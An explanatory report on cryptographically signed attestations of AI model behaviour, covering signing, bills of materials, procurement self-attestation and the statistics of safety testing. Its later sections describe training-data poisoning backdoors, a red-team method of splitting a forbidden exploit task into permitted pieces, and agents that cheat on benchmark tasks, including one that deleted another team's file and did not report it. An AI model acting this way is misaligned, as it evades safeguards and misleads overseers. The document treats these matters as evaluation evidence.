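# Signed attestations of AI model behavior for regulators and public buyers

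## What is a signed attestation of model behavior?

A signed attestation of model behavior is a digital record in which a named party states how an AI model behaved or what safeguards it runs with. A digital signature lets others check who made the statement and whether anyone has altered it since. For example, a testing company might state that one version of a chatbot refused 98 percent of a set of requests for help with cyberattacks. A statement about what a model does when people use it is called a behavioral claim. The party whose key signs the record is the issuer, and the regulator, buyer or user who acts on it is the relying party.

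Regulators and buyers now get most of their information about a model's behavior from unsigned documents. Developers publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's intended uses, training and test scores, and the larger laboratories add longer safety reports. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) point out in *LAMINATOR* that the provider writes the card, so readers have to trust the provider for everything in it. Readers also can't tell from such documents whether the model on sale is the one the developer tested.

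*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) responded to the ethics principles that AI companies were then adopting. These principles were not binding, and outsiders had little means of checking whether a company followed its own. The report drew a comparison with air passengers, who trust the laws, institutions and technology surrounding an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety. It asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge by evidence and argument. It proposed supporting these claims through institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as audit trails) and hardware (such as chips that sign a measurement of what they run). It also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to give developers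 a reason to behave well.

Several of the tools they asked for now exist. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program for signing model files, built by engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) then turned the program's signature format into a standard. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing models in use and judged that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, though they work only if the company running the model cooperates.

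### Digests, keys, certificates and logs

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one bit gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and a digest identifies them in a single line. Large models come as many files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a digest for each file and one signed list of all the digests.

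Signing requires a pair of keys. The private key is a very large random number that the issuer keeps secret. The issuer computes the public key from it and gives that to everyone. The computation is instant, but nobody should be able to reverse it as long as the private key can't be guessed. Helme (2026), however, in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered several private keys of eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for other people's keys on the web. One of them was the number 4. A sound key of that type is chosen from numbers of up to 116 digits, according to an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Compromised TLS Certificates*.

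To sign a record, the issuer's software computes the record's digest and combines it with the private key to produce a number, the signature. Anyone who has the record, the signature and the public key can check whether the signature is valid. Changing even one character of the record changes its digest and makes the signature invalid. A signature moved to another record is invalid for the same reason. Forging a signature without the private key should be infeasible, but signature schemes can weaken over time. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported that researchers forged signatures under RSA, a long-established scheme, without recovering the key. The attack is practical only against 1,024-bit keys, which are already deprecated.

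A public key is a number that doesn't show whose it is. A certificate is a short statement that a given key belongs to a given name, signed by a certificate authority, an organization that checks such claims. The authority's own key may depend on another certificate, but the chain must end at a root of trust, a key or device that must be trusted for every other check to hold.

Long-lived signing keys are at risk of theft, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing each model with a certificate that lasts just long enough for that one signature. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties the certificate to the login identity of a developer or a training system. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in this system that gave permanent signing access to anyone who stole one login token.

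Sigstore also enters each signature in a transparency log, a public record that can be added to but not altered undetected. The log's software combines the digests of neighboring entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single digest covers the whole log. Anyone who has kept an earlier copy of that top digest will notice if an old entry changes. Proving that a record is in a log of a million entries takes only about twenty digests. Logging an entry does not make it true, but a company that watches the log will find signatures made in its name that it never authorized, including those of a rogue employee. Browser makers find the idea useful enough that they plan to merge web certificates and logs into one format, which Google expects to have in production by about the end of 2027 (Ristić, 2026, *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*).

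A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can report which program it is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. A developer could in principle use one to prove a model's test score without showing anyone the weights.

### A sample record

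Suppose that Alder AI, an invented developer, offers a model named Heron, and that Northgate Testing, an invented auditor, has measured how often Heron refuses to help with cyberattacks. Northgate's attestation might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | SHA-256: 7d1e90b4…c40a |
| Serving configuration | System prompt 14; output filter 3.1; temperature 0.7; server software 8.2 (digest 52aa…) |
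| Test suite and version | CyberRefuse 2.1 (digest b3f0…) |
| Number of prompts | 2,000 |
| Result | 1,964 refused (98.2%) |
| Date of test | 1 October 2026 |
| Expiry | 1 April 2027 |
| Issuer | Northgate Testing (certificate attached) |
| Signature | ML-DSA: e81c…07f2 |

The digest of the weights identifies the model more exactly than its name does, since Alder could retrain Heron and keep selling it under the same name. The serving configuration covers everything around the weights that affects the answers. In the sample, this means the system prompt (standing instructions the provider places before each conversation), a separate filter that blocks some outputs, the temperature (a setting for how random the word choice is) and the version of the server software. With the filter off, the same weights might produce far fewer refusals. For this reason, designs in the research literature treat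 the configuration as part of the model's identity. Under the scheme in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), any configuration change produces a different signed report. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) has the hardware sign the system prompt together with each input and output.

Northgate gives a version for the test suite because test makers revise their questions. The digest identifies the exact prompts and scoring rules, and Northgate can publish it without revealing the prompts. The number of prompts indicates how precise the percentage is. If Heron had refused 49 prompts out of 50, its true refusal rate on prompts of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to nearly 100 percent. With 1,964 refusals out of 2,000, the range narrows to roughly 97.5 to 98.7 percent.

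The date is the day of the test. Northgate chose the expiry, March 2027, by judging how long others should rely on the October result, not by measuring anything. If it learns sooner that the result no longer holds, it has to publish a revocation, a notice that people should stop relying on the record. The issuer field holds Northgate's name and the certificate that links the name to a public key.

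The signature covers all the other fields and begins with the name of the signing method. That label is useful because a signing method may need to be replaced. On December 2, 2026, in a press release headed with its advice on an "immediate transition", the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to list where they depend on digital signatures and to move to methods that should resist quantum computers. NSA (2026) added that keys built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Three days later, Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at the two companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods, but wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new US post-quantum standards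 were unaffected.

ML-DSA, the method in the sample, is one of those standards, but even it has lost a little of its security margin. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that separate research from Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA without a practical break. An issuer would do well to keep a way to re-sign its records with another method. A log also helps, because if a signature scheme fails, a forger can create a record with any date on it but can't add it to copies of the log that other people saved before the failure.

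### Checking the record

Suppose a city agency wants to run Heron on its own servers and has received the model files and Northgate's record. Its check goes as follows.

1. The agency decides whether it accepts Northgate's word on this subject at all. CoSAI puts this decision before any calculation.
2. It checks the certificate: whether an authority it trusts signed it, whether it names Northgate, and whether it was in force at the time of signing.
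3. It runs the signature calculation on the record with Northgate's public key.
4. It confirms that the record appears in the transparency log, that the expiry date has not passed, and that Northgate has not revoked it.
5. It computes the digest of the weights it received and compares the result with the record, then does the same for its own serving configuration.

The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the free program mentioned above, gives the same order for checking files, with the signature first and then the digests. Both checks are necessary. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers fed a different digest into the register that stood for the model, as if someone had swapped the model. The signature was still valid, and only the comparison with the expected value exposed the change. The researchers marked that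 case "contested".

A public body can supply the expected value. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that an agency sign a list of the approved digests for its model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and log the list publicly when it adopts the policy. The agency could not then quietly change the approved setup after a disputed decision. Verification is harder for customers who access a model over the internet, because they don't have the weights needed to compute a digest.

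If every step succeeds, the agency knows that Northgate's key signed the record, that nobody has altered it since, and which model files and settings Northgate meant. It still doesn't know whether Heron refused 1,964 prompts, because the signature would be just as valid if Northgate had run no test and typed the number in. CoSAI's general form for such a claim is "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The cryptography is evidence only for the second half, and even there it shows which key signed, not who was holding it. To believe the contents, consumers also need good reason to trust the issuer. Without that, CoSAI's guide goes too far when it says they can believe the contents once the signature checks out. The guide concedes this when it advises them to lower their trust in an issuer found to have made a false claim.

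### Developers, auditors and machines as issuers

A record's value depends heavily on who signed it. The simplest issuer is the developer. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, although those signatures cover the models' files, not their behavior. If Alder signed the sample record itself, it could not later disown the record or edit it undetected, but a buyer would still be taking Alder's word for the score.

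An outside auditor such as Northgate adds a second party's judgment and puts its own reputation at risk. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, offers something similar. As Duddu and colleagues describe it, a provider can send a model to a trusted certifier, which computes some metrics and signs the resulting card. The certifier can vouch only for what it can measure, which excludes, for example, properties of training data that the provider cannot disclose. A model can carry attestations from both its developer and an auditor.

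Finally, the machine that runs the test can sign the result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which the developer sends an encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data, to a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed record that binds the digests of the model and test to the score. Neither party can see the other's secrets or substitute a better score. The hardware for this now exists. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate work despite the similar title, names three generations of NVIDIA chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin) that could run such a benchmark on a secret model.

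A party relying on a machine's signature must still trust whoever chose the test, because a TEE will run a weak test as faithfully as a demanding one. It must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which certifies the keys inside. Duddu and colleagues count the manufacturer as one root of trust and outside certifiers as another, because there are some facts a chip cannot establish by computation, such as where a dataset came from. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cautions that hardware signatures give no protection against a provider who controls the whole attestation system.

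## What do code signing, software bills of materials and self-attestation show?

Ordinary software offers three precedents for regulators and buyers who want signed records about AI models. Publishers sign their programs, list the components, and state in writing that they developed the programs securely. Governments have made some of these records compulsory, though the US government stopped requiring one of them in January 2026.

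### Code signing and SolarWinds

In code signing, a publisher adds a digital signature to a program after compiling it, and the customer's computer checks the signature before installing it. Windows warns users about many unsigned programs, and iPhones refuse to run unsigned programs. The signature protects customers against anyone who alters the program after the publisher signs it, for example on a download site.

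In 2020, malicious software passed signature checks at thousands of organizations. SolarWinds sold a network management program called Orion to businesses and government agencies. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, planted a program on the server that compiled Orion. During each build, the planted program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original when the build ended. SolarWinds signed the result as it signed every release. The infected updates went out from March 2020, and SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed them. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those the intruders went on to exploit.

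In the SolarWinds attack, the company itself signed the intruders' code, so they didn't need to steal its signing key, and better protection for the key would not have stopped them. CoSAI's guide to model signing mistakenly cites the attack as a case of a leaked key. The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds, but customers took it as a sign that the file was safe.

Software engineers have since put more effort into recording how programs are built. A build system can sign a statement listing the source code and tools used in a release. A second party can also compile the same source on a separate machine and compare digests, which would have exposed the swapped file in Orion. Neither measure would catch a backdoor that a trusted programmer wrote into the source.

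### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the contents of a program, which a signature does not show. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an SBOM as a nested inventory, or list of ingredients. The list is useful because security researchers publish flaws by component and version. In December 2021, they disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in a vast number of programs. Many organizations then spent weeks working out which of their products contained it. A buyer with complete SBOMs could have searched them for Log4j.

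In practice, the lists have gaps. Yu and colleagues ran four popular SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects in *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (2024). The tools produced inconsistent lists, and all four left out dependencies, the outside components that a program needs to run. The researchers also showed that an attacker could hide a malicious package by exploiting how these tools read project files. AI coding assistants may be widening the gaps. Trent argues in *SBOMs Under Pressure* (2026) that they routinely bring in code and dependencies that never appear in a traditional SBOM.

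Xia and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and surveyed 65 more for *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023), and found that most third-party software came without an SBOM, which left buyers with no list to use. Neither study measured whether SBOMs had prevented any breaches, so the case for them still rests mainly on how useful they would be in an emergency like Log4j.

In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced the US government's 2021 baseline for SBOMs. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, the number of minimum data fields rose from seven to 17. *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that one new field holds the author's signature and another names the tool that generated the SBOM. These additions help a buyer trace a faulty SBOM to its source, but they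 don't help the buyer notice missing components.

The new baseline creates no legal duty, but other rules do. US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to send SBOMs to the Food and Drug Administration since 2023. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. Most of its other duties, including the SBOM, apply from December 11, 2027. The SBOM need only cover a product's top-level dependencies, the components it uses directly, but Log4j often entered products one or more levels further down. Manufacturers must have the SBOM ready for regulators but don't have to publish it.

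### Self-attestation in US procurement

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021, five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to issue guidance on secure software development. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, to make agencies follow that guidance. NIST's main response was the Secure Software Development Framework, a catalog of practices for software makers.

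OMB's director, Shalanda Young, put the order into effect on September 14, 2022, with memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). Before using a company's software, an agency now had to obtain a self-attestation, a statement by the company that it followed the government's list of secure practices. Besides attesting to the practices, the statement only had to name the company and the products, preferably whole product lines so that one statement could serve every agency. A company that could not attest to a practice could instead explain how it was reducing the risk and submit a plan to fix the problem, and neither the company nor the agency could publish those documents. Agencies could accept an outside assessor's report instead of a self-attestation, and could require one for critical products. They could also ask for an SBOM but did not have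 to.

The first deadline was June 11, 2023. Two days before it, Young postponed collection until a standard form was ready, in memorandum M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023). She also narrowed the requirement so that agencies no longer needed statements from the makers of components inside a product, because she considered the maker of the final product best placed to ensure its security. She exempted free public software such as web browsers because its users cannot negotiate with the producer. The requirement depended on the government's power as a customer, which it lacks when there is no sale. A similar rule for AI would have the same problem with models that anyone can download for free.

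CISA released the form on March 11, 2024. A company official signed it to attest that the company "presently makes consistent use" of certain practices (the wording is from the draft reproduced in Chainguard's *CISA Secure Software Development Attestation Form (Draft)*), including separating the environments in which it builds software, auditing who has access to them, and requiring multi-factor login. Together, these practices would have hindered an intruder on a build server, like the one at SolarWinds. The final version was softer in places. JD Supra's *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms* reports that companies had to keep records of where their code came from only "to the greatest extent feasible". Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Approves Final CISA Secure Software Attestation Common Form* (2024) reports that agencies had three months from the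 form's approval to collect statements for critical software and six months for all other software.

A form of this kind asks a company about its working methods, but a company can follow every listed practice and still ship a serious flaw. Nobody routinely checked the answers. In January 2025, Biden wrote in Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025) that some suppliers committed to secure practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software". Under the order, suppliers would submit their statements in machine-readable form with supporting evidence. CISA would check that every form was complete and test a sample against the evidence, and the National Cyber Director would publish the results by company and software version. Biden also encouraged the Director to refer failures to the Attorney General, since false statements to the government can bring legal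 liability.

None of this took effect, because President Trump's Executive Order 14306 removed the planned checks in June 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* reports. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025), called the checks "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes".

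The basic requirement lasted seven months longer. On January 23, 2026, Russell Vought, Young's successor at OMB, rescinded both memoranda by issuing M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Vought (2026) repeated the fact sheet's phrase and argued that the policy had put compliance ahead of "genuine security investments", kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware. Each agency now decides for itself whether to use the form or ask for an SBOM. An agency that wants an SBOM from a cloud provider should specify that it describe the live system, because a list drawn up from a test version could differ from what customers use. Buyers of AI services face the same difficulty.

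Industry was divided over the change. Patrick Münch of the security company Mondoo, quoted in Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds 'unproven and burdensome' Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026), defended the old rule, M-22-18, because it used federal purchasing power to set a minimum standard for all vendors. Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust, another security company, called it a "knee-jerk reaction" in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, saying it exposed software producers to liability before anyone had established which practices work. Another commentator quoted there doubted that self-attestations are worth much, but noted that Vought recommends the same NIST framework to agencies that the "unproven" requirement was based on. Some vendors may miss the standard form. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that agencies may now each write their own, and that some had already begun altering the common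 one.

The full requirement was in force for about sixteen months, which is little time to judge it. Young's memoranda gave no figures to show that it would work, and neither did Vought to show that it had failed. Young planned to collect statistics on products that fell short of the requirements and on extensions granted, but not on breaches. The clearest evidence against the form is Biden's admission that some suppliers promised good practice while leaving known vulnerabilities unfixed. That is a reason to check suppliers' statements, but the government dropped the checks and later the requirement itself.

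### Signing a model's files

The same tools have begun to carry over to AI. CoSAI's guide sorts the claims that someone might sign about a model into three kinds:

| Claim | What the signer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model has this digest | These are the files Alder AI released as Heron |
| Provenance | This process made the model from these inputs | Alder trained Heron on these datasets |
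| Property | The model has this property | Heron refused 98.2% of a set of prompts |

Integrity and provenance claims are already common for ordinary software. CoSAI adds property claims because people can't easily inspect a model to learn how it behaves. The OpenSSF project's free signing program handles integrity, and its developers plan to add signed provenance. Its format can be extended to include a whole model card in the signed record.

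CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the files in between. The user should check the signature again just before loading the model into memory. If the model comes in several file formats, the user can check only the files needed. These steps protect the model after training, but they would not stop an attack like the one on SolarWinds, in which the tampering happened before the software was signed. If an attacker slips harmful documents into the training data, the developer will sign the resulting model in good faith. Researchers have planted a simple backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters with about 250 such documents.

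A signed provenance record could help investigators trace the damage if it listed the right datasets. A stronger remedy in ordinary software is to build the program again independently and check that the digests match, but this is hardly practical for large models. Retraining one could cost many millions of dollars, and small numerical differences between runs would normally produce different weights, and so a different digest, even if nobody had cheated.

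### Bills of materials for AI

Two established formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. According to CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), the guidance calls for a record of an AI system's models, datasets, software components, providers and licenses. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) stresses that the guidance is voluntary, though it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

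The most useful entry for a buyer is probably the name of the underlying model. Many AI products are built on another company's model, and their buyers may want to know when a flaw is found in it. The list of datasets is harder to rely on. A buyer can scan a program for components missing from its SBOM, though imperfectly, but no comparable scan of a model's weights will reveal all of its training data. The two formats also have room for test scores, where the developer simply enters a number, as in an ordinary model card.

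### Draft formats for model attestations

Some engineers want to link all these records. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Under the proposal, the developer first signs a digest of the training data, then signs a record of the finished weights that includes a digest of the first record. The next record covers any quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. Another covers the deployed copy and gives it a key for signing each answer. An auditor could start from a single answer and follow the digests back to the training data.

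The quantization record addresses a weakness of file signatures. Compression changes every digest, so a signature on the original model does not cover the compressed version, which may be the one people run. Sharif proposes that the developer record how far each layer of the compressed model departs from the original, so that a checker could reject unusually large errors. But even small errors can affect behavior, and the scheme offers no way to predict how.

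The training record shows the limits of such a chain. In Sharif's sample, an invented developer attests to 15 million documents, states that it has licensed all of them, and reports that a screen for poisoned documents flagged none. The digest lets the developer prove that a particular document was in the signed collection, but not that the collection was complete, that the licenses exist or that the screening was effective. A developer that wanted to hide a dataset could leave it out before computing the digest, just as a software company can leave a component out of an SBOM.

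This document is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing unless the IETF takes it up and approves it. Sharif hopes it will join the standards track and labeled it accordingly. Drafts lapse after six months, and this version expired on October 2, 2026. A large quantum computer could break its signature method, and Sharif leaves a replacement to later versions. Sharif also expressly excludes methods for verifying behavior, which "operate at a different layer".

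### Why a model's files don't reveal its behavior

The main difference between these precedents and an attestation of behavior is that a file signature or a component list describes an artifact, and a buyer can check it by examining that artifact. For ordinary software, this often tells the buyer something about risk. If the component list includes an old version of Log4j, the buyer can look up the flaw, learn what it allows an attacker to do, and install the corrected version.

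A model's digest has no such meaning. Slightly changing one of Heron's billions of weights would give the file an entirely new digest but probably leave Heron's answers the same. Briefly retraining Heron on harmful examples would also change the digest, and might make Heron far more willing to help with cyberattacks. Nobody could tell from the two digests which change was harmless. Alder has the weights, but even Alder can't read a refusal rate from them. To measure that rate, someone has to put questions to the model under particular settings and count the refusals.

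## What can a signed claim about behavior establish?

A count of refusals describes past behavior. For example, Heron refused 1,964 of Northgate's 2,000 prompts on October 1. Regulators and buyers mostly care about future behavior, such as whether Heron will help a user break into a hospital's network next spring. An issuer can sign claims about either, and the signatures will be equally valid, so a relying party has to ask what evidence could support each claim.

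### Five claims, from firm to weak

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model this is | These files are Heron | A matching digest | Very little, for someone who has the files |
| How it was made | Alder trained Heron on these datasets | Signed records from the training run; outside inspection | The records may omit a dataset |
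| Which safeguards run | Output filter 3.1 checks every answer | Digests of the configuration, signed by a TEE or checked by an auditor | The filter may not work, or may be off tomorrow |
| How it scored on a stated test | Heron refused 1,964 of 2,000 prompts in CyberRefuse 2.1 | Transcripts of the answers; a repeat of the test | The grading may be wrong, or the test may measure the wrong thing |
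| How it will behave in use | Heron will refuse at least 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks | Random samples of real use; attacks by skilled testers; monitoring after release | Users, requests and settings may differ from those in the test |

The order is rough. For instance, a chip's signature over a running filter may be better evidence than a developer's unsupported statement about its training data. CoSAI's guide would group claims about safeguards, test scores and behavior in use as "property" claims, although the evidence for them differs greatly. Only the claim about behavior in use is a prediction, so nobody can check it on the day of signing.

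Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted organizations. Anthropic also tested the shared model on harmful requests in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly 94.67 percent of the time without a system prompt and 99.53 percent of the time with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The system prompt thus cut the share of harmful responses from 5.3 to 0.5 percent, while a digest of the weights would have stayed the same. Without a system prompt, the five Claude products in the comparison scored within 2.5 percentage points of one another, so adding the system prompt made more difference than switching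 products. The current versions, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November, are again one model with different safeguards.

Proof that a safeguard is running doesn't establish that it works. Alder could truthfully attest to a filter that blocks almost nothing. To find out what the filter does, Northgate would have to test Heron with the filter on, so it would again be relying on test scores.

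A test score also depends on the grading rule. Anthropic graded its harmful-request test so strictly that many answers discouraging drug use failed because they included procedural detail. Anthropic also says its scores for older models differ from those it published earlier because it routinely updates its tests. Northgate's record includes a digest of the prompts and scoring rules, which helps readers check whether two scores came from the same version of a test.

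### How much a sample of prompts can show

Suppose Northgate sends Heron 500 requests for help with cyberattacks, and Heron complies with 12. The observed failure rate is 2.4 percent. Another 500 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. Statisticians often express this uncertainty with a Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the two ends of the interval are

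(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 failures in 500, this gives an interval of about 1.4 to 4.1 percent. If many auditors ran such tests and computed intervals this way, roughly 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. A record that gives only "97.6% refused" omits the possibility that Heron could comply with one such request in 25.

A perfect score also leaves uncertainty about Heron's true failure rate. If that rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.6 percent and 500 prompts, that chance is about 5 percent, so a clean run of 500 can't rule out a rate near 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, ten million such requests would produce about 60,000 failures.

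If no prompt produces a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, a shortcut called the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure. If one of them fails, Northgate needs about 47,000 in total. For a bound of one in a million, it would need three million prompts without a failure. Testing at this scale is practical for short questions that a program can grade, but much less so for tasks in which an AI agent works for hours and a person has to read the transcript.

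These figures also assume that the prompts are independent. If Northgate produced its 500 prompts by rewording 50 basic requests ten times each, Heron would probably respond similarly to all ten versions of a request. The test could then be little more informative than one with 50 prompts, and even if it found no failures, the true failure rate could be almost 6 percent.

Grading errors weaken the result further. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search test transcripts for cheating. It revised this monitor several times and checked it against examples its researchers had found by hand, but it still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If Northgate's grader caught only 80 percent of failures, 500 tests with no detected failures would allow a true failure rate as high as 0.75 percent, rather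 than 0.6 percent.

The interval's most important limit is that it covers only requests like those in the test. If Northgate's staff wrote all 500 prompts in English, the result gives no statistical assurance about requests in Hindi or requests framed as scenes from a novel. Adding more prompts of the same kind narrows the interval but does not make it apply to other kinds of requests.

### Users who search for failures

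Random sampling is least reliable for predicting how a model will behave when people are trying to make it fail. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 offers no protection against someone who finds a prompt that causes a failure and uses it every time.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes results from contests in which people attack AI models for prizes. In the contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 entrants sent 5.7 million messages, and about 2.8 percent of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 entrants ever succeeded, averaging more than 130 breaks each, although entrants sent well over 1,000 messages each on average. If every message had the same independent chance of success, an entrant who sent just 100 would have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Part of the difference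 may come from effort rather than skill, but either way a single failure rate doesn't show how likely a typical entrant or a dangerous one is to succeed.

Attackers can also avoid sending any request that a model ought to refuse. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. In about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. But in ten sessions they split a forbidden task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a fix for a flaw and a test of that fix. Four of these sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, so the added danger may be small. Still, a test that grades one request at a time would have recorded nothing wrong in any of the ten sessions.

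Results can also differ between single requests and longer conversations. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded harmlessly to 99.9 percent of single harmful requests. When a simulated user tried to lead it toward a harmful outcome over several turns, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 84 percent of conversations. The two tests use different grading rules, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Even so, an issuer that signed only the higher figure would be making a true but misleading claim. With the claude.ai system prompt, the conversation score was 100 percent.

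Black-box tests, which only submit inputs and observe outputs, may be unable to detect some failures. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can hide a behavior in a model so that no efficient test of this kind will detect it.

### Two results an issuer might sign

One of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash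 in 62.8 percent.

An average over 25 scenarios can hide a concentrated problem. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would also score 0.8 percent, but a buyer whose work resembled that scenario would face a rate of 20 percent. Repeating each scenario gives a more precise rate for that scenario but adds no new ones. Even if an agent never cheated in any of the 25, up to about 11 percent of scenarios could still provoke cheating, by the same arithmetic as before. That calculation assumes the scenarios are a random sample of real work, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them. A buyer can therefore conclude little from the gap between Astra and Sol, while the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for chance to explain.

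Different tests can give different rates and even different rankings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports cheating rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, which is still in development. A vendor could publish a correctly signed record of whichever result it preferred.

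If Gray Swan signed its results, a vendor could include Astra's score in a bid, and the buyer could confirm that Gray Swan had issued it for a particular version of the benchmark on a particular date. That would be better evidence than a screenshot or a link to a web page that changes. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a signed record could still identify them by a digest. Outsiders still couldn't judge from the signature whether the scenarios resemble their own work. The signature also wouldn't link the score to particular weights. OpenAI keeps those secret, so Gray Swan could give only the model's name unless OpenAI supplied a digest of the weights.

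The definition of a correct answer can also change a score substantially. Suppose Heron correctly answers 97 percent of the simple questions on Northgate's test, with one try at each. Northgate could instead ask each question ten times and count it as correct only if all ten answers were right. If Heron's mistakes were random across questions and tries, its score would be about 74 percent.

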